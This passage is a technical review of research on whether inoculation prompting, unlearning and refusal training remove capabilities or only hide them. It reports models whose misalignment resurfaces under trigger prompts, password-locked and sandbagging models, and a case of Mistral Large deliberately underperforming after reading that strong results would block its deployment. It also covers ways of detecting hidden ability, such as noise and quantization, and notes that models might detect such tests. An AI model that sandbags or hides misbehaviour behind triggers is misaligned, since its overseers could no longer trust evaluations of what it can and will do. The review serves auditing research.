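Inoculation prompting tries to prevent emergent misalignment during training instead of correcting it afterwards. The developer gives every harmful training example a system prompt that accounts for the bad answers, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and leaves the prompt out when people use the model. The developer hopes the model will treat the bad answers as following instructions and won't become malicious in general. The model might instead become misaligned as usual and learn to show the misalignment only when the prompt is present.

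Dubiński and colleagues found good evidence for the second possibility. They trained GPT-4.1 models on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt, then tested these inoculated models with innocent prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". They gave substantial numbers of misaligned answers. The original GPT-4.1 and versions trained on secure code didn't, so the innocent prompts alone can't have caused the misalignment.

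In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to answer personal questions as Hitler would, using the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the models almost never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt. With the training prompt restored, they did so nearly every time, compared with 31 per cent for models trained without inoculation. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back. The effect of other prompts varied a lot between training runs. "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced the persona in 90 per cent of answers from some models and in none from others. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which uses an invented marker word in the prompt, likewise found that negated prompts often still triggered misalignment and that results varied widely between runs.

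The effect is weaker when the training answers come from the model itself. When GPT-4.1 was trained to give false answers to trivia questions, restoring the prompt made 11.6 per cent of its answers misaligned if GPT-4.1 had written the training answers, and 21.6 per cent if another model had written them. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the effect. Companies that use inoculation in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own reasoning and answers, may therefore see a weaker effect than these experiments suggest.

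An informal experiment from August 2026 shows that an auditor can easily misread this test. The experimenter trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice, with either the "malicious, evil" prompt or short neutral facts such as "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all." The table gives the share of misaligned answers to general questions, with the untrained model under the same prompts for comparison.

| Prompt used in training | No prompt at test | Training prompt restored | Untrained model, same prompt |
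|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious, evil" | 0.0% | 36.8% | 39.7% |
| Neutral facts | 0.4% | 22.6% | 0.2% |

The first row isn't evidence of hidden misalignment, because telling the untrained model to be evil makes it behave badly too. The second row is evidence, because a sentence about mosquitoes has almost no effect on the untrained model. Five factual statements that the model had never seen in training, on subjects such as pianos and the rotation of Venus, triggered misalignment in 17 to 25 per cent of answers, but an instruction to use complete sentences didn't trigger it. Many companies put facts such as today's date in their system prompts, so they could easily trigger this kind of misalignment by accident.

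The experimenter concludes that both models learned to be misaligned exactly as usual and that the misalignment was hidden behind a switch. For the "malicious, evil" model, that conclusion depends on measurements of its activations. With the training prompt restored, the activations moved only about halfway from those of a model trained on good medical advice to those of the openly misaligned model, so "partly hidden" would fit the data better than "exactly as usual".

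Another informal experiment produced a switch by mistake. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 supposedly helpful and harmless conversations, and the software silently added to each one the model's default system prompt, which names Qwen and its maker. Afterwards, about 5 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned when the prompt named Qwen, and about 2 per cent when it didn't. Before fine-tuning, the model gave no misaligned answers in either case. The gap appeared in all three training runs, but part of it reflects a rise in incoherent answers, which the scoring excluded. With those answers included, the rates in the first run were 3.5 and 1.9 per cent.

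Both experiments are small, with one base model and one dataset each, and neither gives much idea of how common such switches are in commercial models. The experimenter added the test with new facts to the first experiment after seeing earlier results. The most useful lesson from the two experiments is that an auditor has to try every cue on a model without the suspect training and check what the software inserts when the system prompt looks empty.

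*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) trains an inoculated model to give the same answers with the inoculation prompt as without it. It then tests this repair by restoring the prompt, and also tries paraphrases and other indirect cues, because training against one trigger could leave similar triggers effective.

### Which mechanisms these tests can separate

The clearest result is that refusal training doesn't remove the ability to give unsafe answers. If a cue triggers misbehaviour in a corrected model but not in the original, the correction didn't return the model to its earlier state. But a corrected model that stays well behaved hasn't necessarily returned to that state. It may have lost the behaviour, become newly resistant to it, or not been tested with the right cue. PEARL's results are compatible with any of these explanations.

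Harmless fine-tuning alone still doesn't distinguish suppression from rerouting, because it broke both the ordinary refusals in Guo and colleagues' experiments and O'Brien and colleagues' circuit breakers. Context cues don't distinguish them either. A coding prompt might lead the model into an internal state that produces misaligned answers, or it might lift a block near the output that applies only to ordinary conversation, and the auditor would see the same answers in both cases.

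## Noise, quantization and pruning as tests

An auditor who fine-tunes a model always risks teaching it the answers. Damaging the model instead avoids this risk. Random noise contains no information about birth cities or viruses, so if a model answers more questions correctly after noise is added to its weights, the weights probably already contained the answers and the noise weakened whatever was suppressing them. Rounding the weights (quantization) or deleting some of them (pruning) can work in the same way.

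### Why damage might raise a score

The argument holds only if the noise reaches the block and the block is more fragile than the capability, since noise damages both.

For a single fact, the gate-and-content model gives no reason to believe the first premise. Adding a small random number to a gate of 0.05 changes the behaviour as much as adding the same number to a content of 0.05. The two cases differ when many facts share a gate. Suppose there are 24 facts, and every gate and content number receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the gate was blocked, noise that happens to raise it strengthens all 24 answers together. If the content was deleted, each fact changes separately and the changes mostly cancel out. An auditor who tries five draws and keeps the best would, on average, raise the mean strength from 0.05 to about 0.40 in the blocked model but only to about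 0.13 in the deleted one. The contrast should be greater in a real network, because a fact is a pattern across many weights and random noise is very unlikely to produce the right one.

### Noise and deliberate underperformance

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested the idea on models that sandbag, meaning that they deliberately score below their ability. They added Gaussian noise to the weights and raised its standard deviation from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001. Beyond that, the models became incoherent. They normally repeated this with five random draws and calculated an improvement ratio,

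$$\phi=\frac{m}{b},$$

where $b$ is the accuracy without noise and $m$ is the best accuracy at any noise level.

The models ranged from small Phi-3 models to Mistral Large, which has about 120 billion weights. In most experiments, a prompt told the model to answer wrongly. The accuracy of ordinary models generally declined as the noise increased. The accuracy of sandbagging models often rose to a peak, then fell as the noise damaged the capability too. Ratios were between 1.00 and 1.14 for ordinary models and between 1.18 and 10.3 for sandbagging models.

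The two password-locked models in the study are more relevant here because their behavior came from training rather than a prompt. Without the password, noise multiplied one model's accuracy on school mathematics problems by 5.0 and the other's accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge by 3.1. Noise had almost no benefit when the password was given.

Mistral Large also underperformed without being told to. After reading a note saying that its developers would not deploy it if it did too well at arithmetic, it solved only two thirds of 30 problems. Two noisy versions solved all 30, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the note. The underperformance was very fragile, though, since removing one phrase about monitoring from the prompt also restored full performance.

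The improvement ratio can exaggerate what noise recovers. A ratio above 10 is possible only if the model starts below 10 per cent accuracy, but guessing among four options gives 25 per cent. Noise that only made such a model guess would more than double its score without recovering any knowledge. Guessing can't explain the gains on mathematics problems, where the model has to produce a number.

The ratio also uses the best of about 500 evaluations, so it can never fall below 1, and chance alone will usually raise it above 1. Later results make it hard to accept Tice and colleagues' view that the effect is large enough to recognise without comparing the model with an ordinary one.

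### Weaker results on trained models

Taylor and colleagues tested noise after their blind auditing game, when they already knew which models were underperforming. They tested it on Cedar and Oak, two locked models with 70 billion weights. The average improvement ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models underperformed and 1.04 on tasks where they didn't. The ratios varied so much within each group that an auditor could rarely have classified a single result. When the researchers used a prompt to make models underperform, the ratio was typically about 2.

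They concluded that noise can sometimes reveal tasks on which a model could do better, but it is unreliable and doesn't distinguish sandbagging from an unintentional failure to show full ability. The improvement from noise correlated at 0.74 with how far a model had fallen below the original it was trained from, and the trend was similar with and without the password. Part of this correlation may be an artefact, because an unluckily low score without noise would increase both quantities.

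An innocent cause of poor performance is less of a problem for an auditor of training interventions. If clumsy fine-tuning has made a model worse at a task and noise makes it better again, the capability survived, although the result doesn't show that the intervention suppressed it.

*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared noise with other ways of recovering hidden abilities. The study included two password-locked Mistral models and two that had also gone through circuit-breaker training. The table gives each model's accuracy after each method. Prefilling means writing the first words of the answer for the model, which leaves its weights unchanged.

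| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning, adapter | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Prefilling | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |

The comparison gives final accuracies without the models' scores before noise was added, so noise might have raised the locked models to 15 per cent from something lower. If one of them started at 5 per cent, its improvement ratio would be 3.1, the same as Tice and colleagues found for a locked Mistral model, so the two studies may not conflict. But the noisy models scored below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so their scores aren't evidence of recovered knowledge. The circuit-broken models scored near zero, which means they kept choosing wrong options or stopped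 naming an option at all.

Fine-tuning recovered more than noise in every model, though for one locked model the advantage was as small as two percentage points. Results also varied widely between runs. Prefilling recovered the most in three of the four models. The knowledge was therefore present in at least those three, and an auditor who relied on noise would have missed it.

Noise also had inconsistent effects when the same researchers used prompts to make models underperform. It raised Qwen3-32B's MMLU score from 27 to 56 per cent, almost exactly as much as adapter training did, but GPT-OSS-20B's score fell from 47 to 46 per cent.

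A more capable model might detect the test. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) reports that models can often detect disturbances to their activations. A model that was deliberately underperforming (sandbagging) could in principle use this ability to keep underperforming during the test, although the experiment didn't test sandbagging or noise in the weights.

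### Quantization can bring back forgotten text

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value on a coarse grid so the model takes up less memory. Four bits allow only 16 values, and eight bits allow 256. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that this routine step can undo unlearning.

One test used models with 7 billion weights that had learned the Harry Potter books and then unlearned them. Each model received the start of a passage, and its score shows how closely its continuation matched the real text, with 100 for a perfect match. The last two methods in the table add a loss term that keeps the model's predictions on retained text close to the original model's.

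| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on the books | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with retain term | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

At full precision, the last two models reproduce as little of the Harry Potter books as the retrained one. At 4 bits they reproduce most of what the original does, while the retrained model does no better than before. Quantization can't add knowledge of the books, so this is unusually clear evidence that the text was still in the weights. Averaged over the methods with a retain term, the models retained 21 per cent of the knowledge they were meant to forget when tested at full precision, and 83 per cent at 4 bits.

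Gradient ascent alone is only an apparent exception, because it destroyed the model, which also scored zero on the material it was meant to keep. A model that can't answer anything will pass this test whatever its weights contain.

The test doesn't separate suppression from rerouting. Quantization raised the score of an RMU model, a likely case of rerouting, from 14.2 to 50.5. Another model was trained to say that it didn't know the answers to questions about famous people, which is closer to suppression. Its score on those questions rose from 25.7 to 47.3 after 4-bit quantization, while the original model scored 76.4.

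### Why rounding undoes unlearning

Zhang and colleagues explain the recovery by the small size of the changes that unlearning makes. With $N$ bits, the distance between neighbouring grid values is

$$\Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

where $\max|w|$ is the largest weight in the group. Suppose this is 200, so that the step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. If unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 33, both values round to 25 at 4 bits and the change disappears. At 8 bits they round to 29.7 and 32.8, so most of it survives. Developers tend to unlearn with low learning rates to avoid damaging the model, so most changes are small. *QUAIL* (2026) gives essentially the same explanation.

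The explanation is incomplete because some weights lie close to a rounding boundary. Changing a weight from 37 to 38, for example, changes its rounded value from 25 to 50. If the weights are evenly spread between boundaries, a change of 1 will move the rounded weight by 25 one time in 25, so the average change is still 1. Rounding therefore turns many small, coordinated changes into a few large, scattered ones, and the explanation works only if the scattered changes hide the knowledge less well.

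Experiments support the idea that the size of the weight changes matters. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold and updated only the parts of the model most involved in the forgotten text. One version of NPO then scored 0.0 on the Harry Potter test both before and after 4-bit quantization, whereas without these modifications its score rose from 3.2 to 66.0. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) measures the explanation more directly by counting the updated weights that moved at least half a quantization step. This count only roughly matches the number of changes that survive, because a change of exactly half a step crosses a rounding boundary only about half the time.

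If resistance to quantization depends on the size of the weight changes, it is weak evidence of whether training deleted the knowledge or only blocked it. A developer could block the knowledge with large changes that leave it intact, and the block would survive rounding just as a deletion would.

### Replications and exceptions

*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) repeated the comparison on Llama-2-7B with similar results. Four-bit quantization weakened most of the unlearning, 8-bit had much less effect, and gradient ascent was again the exception. *DurableUn* (2026) compared seven methods by rounding the weights of low-rank adapters. Gradient difference produced the best forgetting at full precision but was the most fragile at 4 bits. The result depends on which weights the tester rounds, because merging the adapter into the model before quantization changes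 the model's behavior.

Other unlearned models have recovered less knowledge when quantized. *KUDA* (2026), which unlearns by changing internal representations, found no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits on either the Harry Potter and news tests or the WMDP questions.

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a less clear case. After quantization to 4 bits, the unlearned model's score on questions about forgotten news articles rose by 9.4 points to 28.8, while a retrained model's score rose by 2.8 points to 35.4. The unlearned model still scored lower than the retrained one, so it passed on final scores. But its score rose more than three times as much, which suggests that unlearning had suppressed some answers below the retrained level and quantization restored them.

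Lee and colleagues, who developed the activation-patching test, applied 4-bit quantization to unlearned models from a pool of 150, all of which had learned facts about *TOFU*'s fictitious authors. Most measures of the models' knowledge changed little. One measure of how easily a tester could extract the forgotten text had an average stability score of 0.97, where 1 means no change. For a single model, a score of 0.97 would mean a change of about 6 per cent. By the same formula, the jump from 13.0 to 75.6 on the Harry Potter test would score 0.29. Quantization therefore does not always cause large recoveries, which may depend on the learning rate, the model or the kind of material.

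Some scores fell because quantization made the models worse at producing text. An earlier scoring rule penalised only increases, so such a fall counted as perfect stability. Lee and colleagues penalise changes in either direction, which keeps an auditor from mistaking a damaged model for one that has forgotten.

### Pruning

Pruning deletes parts of a network, so it could remove a block on a capability and leave the capability intact. It can also remove the knowledge itself or the model's ability to express it. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) tested this on models that had not undergone unlearning. Deleting attention heads, which move information between tokens, made the models reproduce far fewer passages from their training data. Deleting heads at random raised GPT-2-XL's perplexity on ordinary text from 10 to 147. If an auditor finds no sign of a capability after pruning that does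 this much damage, the result mainly shows that the model is broken.

A pruned model's failure to answer a question doesn't prove that pruning destroyed the answer. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) examined 560 questions that pruned models got wrong when they gave their single most likely reply. When the experimenters drew ten replies to each question, at least one was correct for 30 per cent of the questions. An auditor should therefore draw several replies or check the output probabilities, though drawing more replies also gives a model more chances to guess correctly.

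Pruning works better when the auditor knows which components to remove. Niyigaba and colleagues compared each attention head's activity under honest and underperforming prompts to find the heads whose links with related heads had weakened most. Switching off the output of those heads at the last token of the prompt raised Mistral-24B's MMLU score from 24 to 53 per cent, while switching off the same number of random heads lowered it to 22. The same method reached 61 per cent on the circuit-broken base model, where noise had scored zero.

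In that comparison, the capability was intact, and a small change in the right place was enough to release it. Noise probably failed because the random changes either missed the block or did too much damage elsewhere. The method needs access to activations, as does the targeted-noise test in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025). That test adds noise to the words that name a forgotten subject, such as "Harry Potter", and records how each layer's activations change. It then adds those differences back while the model answers, to check whether the subject still influences the output.

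### Interpreting a positive or null result

A score improvement after random damage is strong evidence of a hidden capability, while no improvement is only weak evidence against one. Suppose noise improves the scores of 30 per cent of models that hide a capability and 3 per cent of models that lack it. These figures are invented, but they fit a test that misses most hidden capabilities and seldom gives a false alarm. If an auditor starts out thinking the two cases equally likely, their confidence that the capability is present should rise from 50 to 91 per cent if the scores improve, but fall only to 42 per cent if they don't.

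A positive result justifies this much confidence only if the score rises above chance and a reference model that was never taught the material doesn't improve under the same treatment. Long passages of forgotten text are better test material than multiple-choice questions, because a model can't produce them by luck.

The circuit-broken Mistral models suggest that a block might be the result of rerouting if it withstands noise but not fine-tuning. There is a geometrical reason to expect this. Circuit-breaker training leaves the rerouted activations at right angles to their original direction, in a space with thousands of dimensions. Noise pushes them in a random direction, which is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the original one too, so it rarely turns them back. Fine-tuning follows the gradient, so it can turn them back directly.

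The evidence is too weak to use this pattern as a test. Cedar and Oak hardly responded to noise, and neither had gone through circuit-breaker training, yet training on a single demonstration fully restored their hidden performance. Their password locks might reroute inputs internally, or they might equally be robust blocks near the output. The circuit-broken models also had a password lock underneath, so noise may have failed because it had to weaken two blocks at once. A model that had lost a capability would also hardly respond to noise, and would then improve if the fine-tuning taught it the answers, a possibility that only held-out items could rule out.

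A fair test of the pattern would add a rerouted model to Kaleem's set. Researchers could then apply the same noise and fine-tuning to suppressed, rerouted and never-taught models that differ only in how their training handled the 48 birth cities.

Most of these tests need the developer's help, but not always a copy of the weights. Tice and colleagues' method, for example, requires permission to change the weights but not to see them. An outsider could specify the noise level and random seed and receive only the model's answers, but would have to trust the developer to follow the instructions. Quantization might sometimes need less cooperation. If a provider offers the same model at full precision and at 4 bits, an auditor can compare the two with ordinary prompts.

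## What inspection of weights and activations shows

Researchers who have a model's weights can look directly for surviving knowledge and for whatever blocks it, rather than inferring them from how the model responds to later training or damage. Their findings could therefore be used to check the response tests, provided that different inspection methods give the same result.

### Comparing each neuron with its earlier version

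Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that other developers had unlearned on the cybersecurity part of the WMDP benchmark. Each layer of a language model contains a set of neurons that process one token at a time. Neuron $i$ has an activation $a_i(x)$, which depends on the text $x$, and a fixed list of numbers $w_i$. It adds the product of the two to the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads and adds to. Together, the neurons in one layer add

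$$\sum_i a_i(x)\,w_i .$$

Unlearning can change how strongly a neuron fires or what it adds when it fires. Since an unlearned model starts as a copy of its base model, every neuron has an earlier version, and Shone and Dunlap compared the two versions. This comparison wouldn't work with a reference model trained from scratch without the unlearned material, because its neurons would have taken on different roles in a different order.

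They also concluded that most of the methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. Part of the evidence comes from a different way of scoring WMDP, which normally asks a model to choose A, B, C or D. The alternative is to leave out the letters and compare the probabilities that the model gives to the full text of each answer. *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that some of the 23 unlearned models scored close to 25 per cent when they had to choose a letter, which is no better than guessing. But it also reports that, when the full answers were compared, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right one first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

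A model can rank the right answer first without knowing the subject. The cybersecurity questions may contain giveaways, like the long correct answers that O'Brien and colleagues found in WMDP's biology questions. Such questions would be more common among those the model answered correctly before unlearning than in the full set. Testing a model that was never taught the subject on the same questions would show how much of the ranking result comes from knowledge.

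The ranking can also miss knowledge that a model still has. According to 新智元, models put through two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, ranked the right answer first only 32 to 47 per cent of the time. Their activations on cybersecurity questions had all shifted in one direction. When the researchers cancelled that shift, the figure rose to between 72 and 84 per cent. One direction can't contain the answers to hundreds of different questions, so the models must have kept most of those answers after unlearning.

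### Two ways of hiding an answer

Shone and Dunlap grouped the methods into families by how they lower the score. In one family, according to 新智元, the right answer emerges about halfway through the layers but stops being the top prediction shortly before the output. This family includes gradient ascent, NPO, its variant SimNPO, and TAR, a method designed to withstand later fine-tuning. Some neurons in the models were already active on all kinds of text, and unlearning multiplied their activation by 3 to 50, or by several hundred with TAR. This is suppression by the definition used here. It might also explain why NPO made Kaleem's models worse at naming anyone's birth city, since suppressing an answer through such neurons is likely to affect other answers too.

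*Erase or Hide?* (2025) found a similar pattern by measuring how much each neuron raises or lowers the probability of the target knowledge. It reports that widely used methods consistently leave the positive contributions in place and increase the negative ones. Suppose some neurons add 5 points to the target answer's score and others subtract 1. To bring the score to zero, erasure would reduce the 5 to 1, whereas these methods would raise the 1 to 5.

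The other family works more like a trigger. When the model reads text about cybersecurity, something disrupts its internal computation, and on other text it works normally. This mechanism is close to rerouting, and Shone and Dunlap call it "backdoor"-like. The methods that looked most successful in the ordinary letter test belong to this family. Two years earlier, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* described RMU, with its push towards a random vector, in much the same way.

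In some of the models, Shone and Dunlap restored a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. A companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that making a model get one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. 新智元 gives a range of 44 to 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested. If unlearning had removed the answers to hundreds of questions, restoring a few dozen neurons should not bring many of them back.

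The companion piece also shows why it is hard to remove one piece of knowledge without damaging others. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" in answer to questions about both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. A developer who deleted that neuron to remove the hacking knowledge would also weaken the model's knowledge of a harmless fact.

### Probes on image classifiers

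It is feasible to retrain a reference model for every case with image classifiers. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, trained networks on three labelled photo datasets and used several methods to make them forget one or more classes, such as airplanes. They then froze each network up to its last layer and trained a linear probe on the features, using labelled images of every class, including the forgotten ones.

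When the network was made to forget one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 by training on random labels, its accuracy on that class dropped from 94 per cent to zero, but the probe still reached 92.5 per cent. The output accuracy collapsed within the first few iterations of unlearning, while the probe's accuracy hardly changed.

Gao and colleagues trace the effect to the last layer, which holds one list of weights per class. In a well-trained classifier, each list points in the same direction as the average features of its class. After unlearning, this still holds for the retained classes, but the forgotten class's weights point elsewhere. For gradient ascent, and under idealised conditions, they prove that the best new weights for the forgotten class $k$ are

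$$w_k=-(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k,\qquad 0<\gamma<1,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average of its features. The weights point directly away from the images they used to recognise. Training the last layer alone usually lowered the output score about as well as training the whole network, so the usual test would accept a model in which every feature of the forgotten class was untouched. Few published examples fit the definition of suppression as neatly.

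Including the retrained networks makes the probe results harder to interpret. The table gives the probe's accuracy on the forgotten classes. NegGrad+ is a form of gradient ascent, and SCRUB trains the network to diverge from the original on the forgotten images.

| Network | CIFAR-10, one class | CIFAR-100, one class | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% | 66.1% |
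| Retrained without the classes | 77.4% | 85.2% | 30.4% |
| Random labels | 92.5% | 79.0% | 57.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 67.2% | 54.7% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 72.4% | 56.9% |

A network that has never seen an airplane still learns about shapes, edges and backgrounds, and these may be enough for a probe trained with labels to separate airplanes from trucks. On CIFAR-100, the retrained network had a higher probe score than all the others, including the original. That result comes from a single class with few test images, but it's enough to show that a high probe score doesn't prove that anything survived unlearning. The Tiny-ImageNet column is the best evidence of hidden knowledge, because all three methods score far above the reference there.

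Kaleem's invented birth cities avoid this problem because they are independent, but image classes are related to one another, as most real knowledge is.

Gao and colleagues respond by trying to remove more information than retraining does. They tie the last layer's weights to the class averages, so that unlearning has to change the features and not just those weights. They report that a probe consistently finds less information after this change than after retraining, but their results support this for only one of the five methods they modified. The modified random-label network still correctly classified 81 per cent of the images in the CIFAR-10 class it was meant to forget. The one method that succeeded, UNSIR, lowered the probe's accuracy on that class to 31 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for a network that had never seen it. This may be useful, but it goes beyond removal, because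 the network is now worse at telling these images apart than if it had never been trained on them.

### Restoring features from the original network

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested 12 unlearning methods, including retraining, on a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a large collection of labelled images. They fine-tuned it on two smaller sets of photographs, then made it forget birds in one and gas pumps in the other.

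They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found the features most specific to the forgotten class. At one layer of the unlearned network, they set these features to values from the original network, then let the remaining layers finish the computation. They counted the information as suppressed if the network predicted the class again, and as deleted if it didn't. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten class after restoration for some of the methods, all of which had scored 6 per cent or less before it.

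| Method | Birds, layer 8 | Birds, layer 10 | Gas pumps, layer 8 | Gas pumps, layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from the checkpoint | 95.7% | 99.4% | 43.4% | 99.0% |
| Random labels | 100% | 100% | 4.3% | 99.8% |
| SCRUB | 100% | 100% | 0.3% | 95.9% |
| SalUn | 63.3% | 96.3% | 33.2% | 100% |
| EU-K | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Retraining started from the pretrained checkpoint and used only the retained images, yet the forgotten class could be almost completely restored. Jang and colleagues conclude that features from pretraining persist through retraining, which is plausible because ImageNet-21K has thousands of categories, many of them birds. They recommend methods that change the middle layers directly, such as EU-K, which resets layers and was the only method with no restoration anywhere.

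However, the test adds some of the information it is meant to detect. The restored values come from the original network, and Jang and colleagues amplify the difference between the two networks tenfold before passing the result on. The later layers then receive a strong "bird" signal whether or not the unlearned network could have produced one. A positive result therefore shows that the later layers can still use the signal, but not that the earlier layers still compute it. Similarly, the zero for EU-K does not show that the early layers stopped detecting birds, because a method that reset only the late layers could score zero simply by leaving them unable to use the signal.

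The results look considerably different when the baseline is the retrained network instead of zero. At layer 8, only four of the other eleven methods left birds more restorable than retraining did, and only one did so for gas pumps.

### What "never taught" has to mean

Jang and colleagues define deletion as the complete removal of class-specific representations from all layers, and retraining fails that standard. Under the definition used here, retraining always counts as removing the fine-tuning images, because the retrained network is itself the never-taught reference for those images, though not for birds, which were already in the pretraining data.

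So a claim that something was "removed" has to include what was removed and from which stage of training. If a hospital fine-tunes a public model on its patients' scans and one patient withdraws consent, the right reference is the same public model fine-tuned without that patient's scans. The model doesn't have to lose general knowledge, such as what a lung looks like. If the target is knowledge of dangerous viruses, a reference pretrained on that material is useless, and the developer has to filter the pretraining data, as O'Brien and colleagues did. An auditor could judge the same model a success or a failure depending on the reference used.

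Requiring that no trace of the topic be readable in any layer would avoid the choice of reference, but Gao and colleagues' probes show that even a network that has never seen the topic may not meet that requirement. *Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a commentary on the experiments with English and Korean, proposes a different criterion based on whether the network ever built the structure behind an ability. It suggests that the only things that work are never learning the material or damaging the model until that structure is gone, and that probably no efficient method of unlearning a finished model will be robust. It adds that enough damage seems necessary but doesn't guarantee success. This fits Jang and colleagues' retrained network, which had built its bird detectors before any attempt to make it forget birds. But the criterion is hard to test directly, because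 there is no agreed way to recognise the relevant structure in the weights. The amount of training needed to relearn the topic, measured against a suitable reference, remains the more practical definition.

### A handle is not always a bottleneck

Even when researchers find a component that controls a behaviour, the model may be able to produce that behaviour in other ways. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) distinguish between causal handles and complete bottlenecks among sets of sparse autoencoder features. A set of features is a causal handle if changing it changes the behaviour. It is a complete bottleneck if, while those features are held at chosen values, no permitted disturbance elsewhere in the activations can restore the behaviour.

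Suppose a model gives an answer whenever $0.7p+0.4q$ exceeds 0.5, and features $p$ and $q$ both normally equal 1. Setting $p$ to zero lowers the total to 0.4 and the model stops giving the answer, so changing $p$ can control the answer. But if $q$ then rises to 1.5, the total reaches 0.6 and the model gives the answer again, even though $p$ is still zero.

Cui and colleagues ran this kind of test on real models. They held the chosen features fixed while searching for small changes to the activations that would restore the behaviour without acting on those features. In the unlearning experiment, they used only biology questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four options, which makes lucky guesses unlikely. Fixing the features had changed the answer in 91 cases, and the search restored 90 of them with no measurable change in the fixed features. In a grammatical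 task, where GPT-2 Small must identify which of two people in a sentence received something, the search restored the behaviour in all 37 cases. It also restored most of the answers that the model had refused to give because refusal features were fixed.

These recovery rates don't measure how much knowledge survived, because the search aims at the correct answer and a large enough change to the activations could make a model give almost any answer. Running the same search with wrong answers as targets would show how much of the success comes from steering. The ambiguity matters little in these experiments because fixing a feature while the model runs doesn't alter its weights, so the knowledge was certain to be there. In a model whose state is unknown, the same search could "recover" facts that training had removed. Whether a set of features counts as a complete bottleneck also depends on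 how large a change the tester permits.

The result matters for other uses of sparse autoencoders too. An autoencoder never reproduces activations perfectly, so for activations $h$ and their reconstruction $\hat h$ there is a remainder $h-\hat h$. Standard practice is to edit the features and add the remainder back unchanged:

$$h_{\text{edited}}=\text{decode}(\text{edited features})+(h-\hat h).$$

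Anything in the remainder passes through unchanged. In the refusal experiment, Cui and colleagues found that the recovered behaviour passed mainly through this remainder, and much less through other visible features. A test that restores or deletes only visible features, like Jang and colleagues', misses that part of the model, so its zeros are less trustworthy than its high scores. For the same reason, the few dozen neurons that restored some answers in Shone and Dunlap's models may be only one part of the block.

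### Do real methods fit the three categories?

The neuron study supports the idea that suppression and rerouting are different mechanisms, but it also shows how closely related they are. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so both mechanisms amount to adding some shift $s$ to the activations $h$ that the model would otherwise have had:

$$h'=h+s .$$

In late suppression, $s$ arrives after the model has worked out the answer. In trigger-like disruption, $s$ arrives earlier and disrupts the calculation, though the information needed for it may still be present. "Rerouting" is therefore a slightly misleading name, because the input may follow its old path with a lot of added noise.

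Researchers with access to the weights could use a working criterion to distinguish whether training suppressed, rerouted or removed an answer. If the answer becomes readable at some layer and then disappears, training suppressed it. If it is never readable but appears once the researchers cancel the shift that training added to the activations, training rerouted it. If neither happens, removal is possible but unproven, since the researchers may have looked for the wrong shift. The line between suppression and rerouting is not sharp, because training can add the shift at any layer.

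| Method | Closest category | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels, in image classifiers | Suppression | Restoration fails at some layers |
| NPO | Suppression | Invented facts were also fainter in the middle layers |
| Gradient ascent and gradient difference | Suppression | Close to removal for invented birthdays |
| RMU | Rerouting | Part of its effect seems to lie deeper |
| Filtering the training data | Removal | Related knowledge remains |

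The complications for NPO and the gradient methods both come from facts that models learned by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger suspect that such facts are easier to remove than the pretraining knowledge that Shone and Dunlap studied. If so, the category depends on the kind of knowledge as well as the method, and an auditor can't determine it from the method's name alone. The choice of weights to train also matters. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2025) found that robustness differed starkly depending on the technique used to locate the components to train.

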